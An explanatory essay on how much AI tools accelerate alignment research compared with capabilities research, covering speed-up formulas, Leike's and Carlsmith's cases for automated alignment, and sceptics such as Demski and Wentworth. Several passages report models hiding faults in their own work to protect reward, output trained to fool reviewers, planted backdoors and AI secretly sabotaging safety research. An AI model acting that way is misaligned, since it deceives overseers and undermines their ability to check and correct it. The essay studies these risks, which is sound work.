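share left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

In this formula, x_H and x_A are the spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, an agent can find 60 of them, and each run finds three quarters of those 60 that are still undiscovered. The first run finds 45, and the second finds only about 11 of the remaining 15. More runs of the same agent will never find the other 40 improvements, which require people or a better model.

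The speedrun fits this pattern. Two improvements made with AI cut training time by about 1% each, while a training algorithm invented by people cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty guess that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied program as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but that after that the agent would stop finding improvements. Newer models can probably find more, but the gains from each new model would shrink in the same way.

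Finally, AI creates work that did not exist before, because someone has to review what it produces. The rule can include this as an extra term, c, for the new work as a share of the original time:

speed-up = 1 / (Σ (pᵢ / sᵢ) + c)

If the researcher in the example spends three hours a week checking AI output, c is 0.075 and her speed-up falls from 1.41 to 1.28.

### From faster people to faster progress

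Suppose everyone at an AI company had the speed-up of 1.41 from the first example. The company's research would still speed up by less, because experiments need computing power and faster researchers have to share the same supply. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a labour speed-up of 1.41 becomes a progress speed-up of 1.21, and Kwa's estimate of 2.83 for Anthropic becomes 1.77. If computing power triples in a year, as Kwa says it currently does, that alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.6. A rise in a company's pace is therefore evidence of help from AI only if someone has separated out the effect of added computing power.

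The exponents are uncertain. In theory, when a company spends its research money as productively as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of a third, the labour speed-up of 1.41 would raise the pace of research by only 12%. The paper also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, which shows how heavily such companies depend on experiments.

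It is also unclear how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. An earlier attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, or with both. Alignment teams could easily answer the same question, which would show whether the exponents for AI companies apply to them.

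Forecasters also discount labour gains because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models that split research into many tasks. The models combined the available computing power with the share of tasks that AI could do, then used an economic growth model to convert the total into progress.

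*AI Futures Model* later estimated that AI was as useful to a leading company as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. In its model, this is equivalent to making the existing engineers work only 1.34 times as fast, which is the square root of 1.8. Another modeller used an exponent between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of a square root, which would give a factor between 1.06 and 1.19. These exponents are judgements, and the choice between them matters more than most of the measured differences between tools.

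At the end of 2024, the same group estimated the speed-up in algorithmic progress at a factor of 1.05, lower than most estimates from the researchers it had polled. It thinks researchers underestimate how much of a labour gain fails to become algorithmic progress, though its estimate and theirs also use slightly different starting points.

Progress also becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. They estimate that the research effort behind these gains, in staff and computing power, also triples every year. So companies have had to keep increasing their effort just to improve efficiency at the same rate.

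A single jump in productivity therefore speeds up progress only for a while. If AI doubled a company's total research effort once and then helped no further, efficiency would eventually be twice what it would otherwise have been. If efficiency normally triples each year, the company would end up about seven and a half months ahead (ln 2 / ln 3 years) and then continue at its old pace. To stay faster, it would need AI's contribution to keep growing.

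AI's contribution could keep growing if better models help build still better ones. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, this loop sustains an acceleration without more staff or computing power if:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate. The last term is about 6.5, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

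Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI now multiplies productivity by four. If it made no difference at the time of the older model, productivity has risen by about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI has only doubled productivity, the rise is about 4% per point.

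Either figure suggests the loop is not yet self-sustaining. However, the gain per point has been rising. In a short summary of the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and does not rule out rapid acceleration. No similar calculation exists for alignment, which has no agreed measure of progress comparable to algorithmic efficiency.

### Two kinds of alignment work

The same tools can help one alignment researcher much more than another. The next table applies the speed-ups from the first example to two invented schedules, one for an experimental project with a lot of code and one for conceptual work.

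| | Empirical project | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10% | 20% |
| Writing and discussion | 20% | 35% |
| Thinking | 10% | 40% |
| Coding | 45% | 5% |
| Waiting for runs | 15% | 0% |
| **Time speed-up** | **1.61** | **1.22** |
| With three hours of checking a week | 1.44 | 1.12 |
| With instant coding | 2.13 | 1.25 |
| With thinking 1.5 times as fast | 1.70 | 1.46 |

The empirical researcher gains most from better coding agents, which do almost nothing for the conceptual researcher, who would benefit far more from a tool that made thinking 1.5 times as fast. Current models may not do this, judging by the agent foundations researcher who found them almost always useless for new theory.

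Even 1.22 may be too high for conceptual work, because some researchers work out their ideas while writing. If a model drafts a forum post, the researcher saves writing time but may lose some of that thinking, and the idea might be worse as a result.

The gap between the empirical and conceptual researchers may be smaller across the field. With Greenblatt's exponent, the empirical speed-up of 1.61 would make research only 1.30 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. This probably understates the gain, because the time spent waiting for runs already reflects some of the limit on computing power, and projects with small models need less of it. Conceptual work needs hardly any computing power, so its speed-up of 1.22 doesn't need this adjustment, but faster writing also gives other researchers more to read and check.

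## Whether the speed-up would be decisive for alignment

How much a speed-up matters depends on how much work alignment still needs and how long the field has to do it. Working even 1.2 times as fast might be enough if the field would otherwise miss its deadline by a few months, but 1.6 times as fast will not be enough if alignment needs another century of research. Most people who expect AI to be decisive are thinking of systems stronger than today's assistants, which would do most of the research themselves.

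### The case that it could be decisive

Jan Leike made this case in 2022, when he worked on OpenAI's alignment team. In *alignment mvp*, he suggests aiming for a "minimal viable product", a system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones, instead of a complete solution. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need internet access or have to reveal everything it knows. Leike thought that a shortage of skilled people was the main limit on alignment research at the time, and that automation would let organisations turn computing power into progress.

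The plan works only if evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. If so, a model can write a thousand proposals and researchers only have to recognise the good ones. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that evaluation is easier, with examples from sport, consumer products and academic publishing. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet in an experiment at the conference, review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

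This evidence is weaker than it seems. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree and both be wrong. In TASTE, researchers at first agreed on alignment proposals only about as often as they would by chance.

Leike also lists cases where evaluating work is harder than producing it. Someone who wants to cheat can hide a flaw, for example by planting a weakness in a model through the random numbers used in training. If reviewers suspect that code is dangerous, they can't simply run it to see what happens, so rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

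Even unintentional mistakes become a problem when a model produces many ideas. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they accept 9 sound ones and 99 unsound ones. Generating more proposals would not improve this ratio. Reviewers would have to accept fewer than 1% of the unsound proposals for even half of the accepted ones to be sound.

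The ratio gets worse if developers train the model on the reviewers' verdicts. A commenter in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that rewarding proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Leike argues that doubts about evaluation would apply to human research too, because if nobody can tell good alignment work from bad, a person who finds a solution can't convince anyone to use it. That is a fair point, but human researchers produce far fewer proposals, and nobody trains them on millions of verdicts.

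OpenAI adopted Leike's idea in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align much smarter systems. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years. The plan had three parts:

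1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, using AI to help with the judging and studying how models behave on tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Check the resulting model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose and confirm that the checks catch them.

The commentary *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the resources but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that the team collapsed before the four years were up. Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic and is still optimistic, though he conceded in January 2026 that the field is working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

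The most detailed recent case is *Can we safely automate alignment research?* by Carlsmith, another Anthropic researcher. It describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and in the other, it improves people's ability to make AI safe. If the first loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour, people will probably run out of time, unless little safety work is needed or developers hold back. On this view, automating alignment research is close to a requirement.

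Carlsmith adds that aiming for an automated researcher is at least as feasible as solving alignment by hand. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an aligned system with the abilities of a top human researcher, and it would help with the rest. The argument shows that the automated route is possible if the human route is, but leaves open whether either is possible. A developer who takes the automated route may still trust the system too early.

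He is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proof. He would automate that work first and use it to test ways of supervising conceptual work, where people have little to rely on except careful thought. He expects the plan to fail if people can't evaluate the research, if the AI systems secretly work against it, or if companies don't give it enough time, staff and computing power.

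### Where today's tools stand

*Automation collapse*, by Irving, Korbak and Hilton, distinguishes four levels of automation. At each level, the aim is a method for producing AI systems that are both capable and safe.

| Level | Who designs the method | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | They make sure that the details can't make the method unsafe |
| 2 | AI | They look at test results from the systems that the method produces |
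| 3 | AI | They also study the method itself and the reasoning behind it |
| 4 | AI | They don't, because they trust the AI to know when it is right |

Transformer places current assistance at level 1, which includes models that write code, run experiments and plot results under supervision. Summarising papers, suggesting objections and completing code also belong there. Anthropic's automated studies, in which agents invented training methods that a program scored, look more like level 2. The two agent-written papers that experts rejected were a small attempt at level 3, and in that case the human check worked.

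Irving and his co-authors argue that level 2 saves less human work than it seems to. Suppose an agent invents a training method and the resulting model passes every test. To trust the model, developers need a reason to believe the tests would have caught an unsafe one. They can get this by studying the method, which is level 3. Otherwise they need an argument, prepared in advance, that the agent, workspace and tests are together safe. They have then in effect designed a safety method themselves and used AI for the details, which is level 1.

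The agents may still find good methods much faster than people would. But people have to build the safety argument, which limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If that argument makes up 40% of the work and AI does everything else instantly, the whole job becomes only 2.5 times as fast.

### The case that it is marginal

Abram Demski, who works on mathematical and philosophical questions in AI safety, reported in 2024 that language models helped him with programming but gave him "garbage" on technical safety questions. When code didn't work, he could keep pointing out the problems until it worked. On safety questions, the models agreed with whatever he said and repeated his points. When they attempted a longer argument, it was usually wrong.

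Demski had expected the two tasks to be similar, because both turn a description in ordinary language into something formal. He had run no systematic test, though, and he offered another explanation, that models tend to help beginners more than experts and he may be a better safety researcher than programmer. One reader replied that many people in AI safety spend much of their time on fairly ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where the complaint applies less.

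He had mostly used models older than Claude 3. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), he reported that newer models were clearly better but still useful to him only as a sounding board. When he asked them to solve a technical problem, they would write a plausible-looking proof that assumed its conclusion in one of the steps. Mistakes also became harder for him to catch as the models improved. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and with OpenAI's o1 he needed longer to find the holes. He added that he could always ask for a computer-checkable version of the proof, and treat the attempt as a failure if the model couldn't supply one.

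Those models are also old now, but the 2026 discussion among agent foundations researchers suggests that the divide between programming and new theory has persisted, at least in one small team.

Computer-checked proofs solve only part of the problem. Leike points out that people could safely use a theorem-proving system even if they didn't trust it, because a simple program can verify its output. But the program confirms only that a theorem follows from the definitions used. For example, a proof that a model is honest doesn't rule out misleading answers if the definition of honesty allows any answer that is literally true.

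In one forum discussion, a participant argued that anyone who bets on AI assistants should say which questions they would ask, which hypotheses they would test or which statements they would try to prove. Naming the idea whose absence is holding up the field would count as an answer, but "brainstorming" would not. One reply listed chores such as running experiments, connecting hundreds of pages of drafts to earlier work and summarising meetings. Another rejected the demand, arguing that a general model shortens whatever line of thought a person starts.

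Both replies are reasonable accounts of how an assistant helps a person, but neither identifies a step the field still has to take to reach a solution. The participant who asked the question also thought that once an AI could summarise a deep disagreement about alignment to both sides' satisfaction, general AI would be at most five years away. If so, researchers would have little time to use an assistant good enough to help with the hardest questions before general AI arrived.

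John Wentworth, another theoretical researcher, wrote that programming an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months. If a typical project needs two days of programming and 30 days of thought, removing all the programming makes it only about 7% faster. He gave these estimates before coding agents existed, but better agents would change the figure only if they also helped with the thinking, or if running many experiments could replace some of it.

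Wentworth still finds it plausible that tools could double the speed of the steps that limit progress on hard problems, and perhaps increase it five- to tenfold at the optimistic end. He thinks toolmakers would need first-hand experience with those problems to achieve this.

He is more pessimistic about handing over the research. His 2023 essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares the human researchers to a client who hires an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense, or to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and so may be satisfied with work that fails. Developers usually improve a product by finding and fixing its failures, which they can't do if they don't notice them.

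In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Interpretability tools show that the model is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. A manager concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so its answer can be trusted, although the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is any good. Wentworth admits that many people would spot this mistake and expects real ones to be subtler.

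*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls this kind of worry "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they don't know how to do the research, so a model trained on their judgements may just repeat their errors.

A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that understanding an idea is usually easier than inventing it, and suggests training the AI to explain its work as usefully as possible. But the reviewer concedes that people can't easily test whether explanations that are reliable on familiar problems remain so on alignment, and that a reckless company might follow a reckless plan its AI had suggested. The reviewer expects some benefit from outsourcing if developers move one step at a time and have strong safeguards, some of which nobody yet knows how to build.

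Wentworth's remedy is for people to learn more about the hard parts of alignment. Even partial knowledge helps, because it makes a client somewhat more likely to notice a failure. If he is right, a researcher who lets AI do all the thinking on a project saves time now but becomes worse at checking AI's later work.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, also worries about plausible but wrong output, often called slop. He told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". As models get smarter, people will find it harder to notice when a model's flawed reasoning is misleading them. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid*, he suggests that if AI-assisted alignment ends in disaster, the typical cause could be such errors rather than deliberate sabotage.

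Training may encourage the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that models learn not to point out faults in their own work because doing so would reduce their reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified at once when asked. This suggests that asking for the faults separately is an easy precaution, though such criticism did not keep the two papers from being rejected.

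*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote, gives four reasons why undetected errors may be more common in automated research than in human research:

- Training against human reviewers removes the mistakes they catch and leaves those they are most likely to miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that don't look like human ones, so reviewers don't know where to look.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate.
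- Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Having several models check each result helps less if the models make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model and tend to miss it in the same cases, both may miss it nearly 20% of the time.

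A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* disputed that slop is a separate danger, arguing that an AI that produces slop doesn't work very well, so its ideas for making AI more capable should be as bad as its ideas for making AI safe. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model now, and discard it if it doesn't, but they can't quickly test what the change will do after several more generations. Bad ideas about capabilities therefore get filtered out, while bad ideas about long-term safety can survive. If he is right, a flawed assistant speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research.

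### The relative-speed argument

Leike acknowledged this danger in 2022. Most alignment work looks like ordinary machine-learning research, with the same data, code and training runs, so an AI that can automate one can probably automate the other. A reader of his longer essay worried that alignment would then always lag behind, and that people would lose control once a system became powerful enough.

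A simple model makes the worry precise. Let A be the years of unaided work that alignment still needs and C the years until dangerous capability arrives without AI's help. If AI speeds up progress in the two fields by factors of a and c, alignment is ready in time when:

A / a < C / c, or equivalently a / c > A / C

Suppose alignment needs 10 years and dangerous capability is 8 years away. Both numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

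| Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Alignment ready after | Dangerous capability after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years late |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | 1.3 years late |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5 years | 5.3 years | 4 months early |
| 2 | 1.7 | 5 years | 4.7 years | about 4 months late |

Making both fields 1.5 times as fast is not enough, because the deadline also moves closer. Alignment succeeds only if its speed-up is more than 1.25 times the speed-up in capabilities. The last row assumes that AI makes capabilities progress about 1.7 times as fast, as METR's figures imply for Anthropic. Alignment would then have to become more than 2.1 times as fast.

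The model also implies that tools decide the outcome only within a narrow range. With speed-ups of 2 and 1.5, the ratio is 1.33. If dangerous capability is 8 years away, tools turn failure into success only if alignment needs between 8 and about 10.7 years of work. The field would succeed without the tools if alignment needed less work than that, and would fail even with them if it needed more.

AI tools can also make alignment late when it would otherwise have been ready in time. For example, without AI, alignment might take 7 years and dangerous capability might arrive after 8. If AI speeds up alignment by a factor of 1.3 and capabilities by a factor of 1.7, alignment takes 5.4 years, but dangerous capability arrives after 4.7.

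Some alignment work may be impossible to speed up, such as watching how a deployed system behaves over time. If such work takes 2 of the 10 years and capabilities research is 1.5 times as fast, the other 8 years of work have to fit into 3.3 years. The required speed-up on that part rises from just under 1.9 to 2.4. The model also leaves out that both speed-ups will change as AI improves, and that alignment may not be a fixed amount of work that the field either finishes or doesn't.

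### Which side the tools favour

There are good reasons to expect capabilities research to gain more. Carlsmith notes that much of it aims to raise a clear number, such as a test score, which makes results easy to evaluate. A lot of empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people judge whether a result is interesting and fits the evidence. Those judgements are harder, but people have a good record of making them. Conceptual alignment research is closer to philosophy, where the record is much weaker. This ordering fits what OpenAI's pretraining and safety researchers said about where their ideas came from.

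Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields having the same difficulty. Companies want AI that does good science, so they have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem. In the forum discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one participant expects this pressure to extend to conceptual thinking, because ordinary science requires such thinking. But the solutions could arrive after AI has greatly sped up capabilities research, leaving little time to use them.

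Leike mentions an argument that speeding up researchers would help alignment more than capabilities. The argument is that AI progress has come mostly from more computing power, which had been doubling about every 3.4 months compared with every 16 months for efficiency, and that alignment is short of people. He doesn't give this much weight, since the trend may not last and a single new idea could matter a lot.

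Greenblatt's formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose AI makes researchers in both fields twice as productive and computing power stays the same. With his exponent of 0.55, capabilities research becomes 1.46 times as fast. Alignment research on small models may depend less on computing power. If its exponent is 0.8, which is a guess, it becomes 1.74 times as fast. The ratio is 1.19, which favours alignment but is below the 1.25 in the example.

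The opposite is probably true for conceptual work. With the speed-up of 1.22 from the invented schedule in the previous section, the ratio is only 0.83. A field that needs new theory before it can finish would fall behind, even if its experiments went faster than those of its rivals.

Nobody has measured both fields in the same way, so these ratios are only illustrations. The little direct evidence available gives no reason to assume that general coding agents favour alignment.

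### Proposals to favour safety work

Demski argued in 2024 that developers should treat making models more useful for safety than for capabilities as a safety goal in itself. He proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them and train models on their feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries too little information for this, so he sketched a richer tool:

1. The researcher highlights a faulty passage and chooses or writes a correction.
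2. The model suggests a change to its written principles that would prevent the same fault in future.
3. The tool shows how the change would affect other answers, and the researcher revises it until the side effects are acceptable.

He wanted the researchers in these pairs to have their own ideas about how to solve alignment. Otherwise "use AI to speed up alignment" could become the whole plan, with no research ideas for the AI to speed up. The proposal addresses the right gap, but experts would have to spend a lot of time giving feedback, and they would often disagree.

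Leike suggests using AI for tasks that help alignment in particular, such as clarifying its basic concepts or choosing better projects. Better choices could make the work much more effective even if the engineering got no faster. But he admits that choosing projects is the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment is in doubt. Current models have also done poorly at it.

He also expects automation to make it easier to move resources. Once computers can do research, a company can give alignment more computing power whenever its safety methods fall behind, without finding and training new people. That changes the ratio only if the company decides to do it. Companies can already shift people, as OpenAI did when its safety work grew in 2026.

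Other proposals would make models more reliable in general. Herd wants them to get better at noticing their own errors and confusion. Demski wants them to apply what they know consistently and to prefer a valid step over a convincing conclusion. But capabilities researchers would benefit from such models too. One commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* remarked that if a project brings helpful and dangerous abilities forward by the same amount, alignment researchers could get the same result by waiting for better models. Such work helps the field only if it brings the helpful abilities forward by more than the dangerous ones.

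Irving and his co-authors suggest looking for versions of a safety method that need less automation. These could run on weaker models, which would be available earlier and less likely to be misaligned. For instance, developers could build a narrow attacking model that rewrites inputs until another model misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design its own experiments to expose bad behaviour. This approach would give alignment researchers more time rather than speed up their work, and capabilities researchers would have little use for it.

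Carlsmith thinks that holding back capabilities remains extremely important even if automation works. Tools and delays can reinforce each other. In the example where alignment takes 10 years and capabilities take 8, capabilities would have to be delayed by two years without AI. If AI makes both fields 1.5 times as fast, a delay of 16 months is enough, provided that alignment researchers can keep using the tools during the delay.
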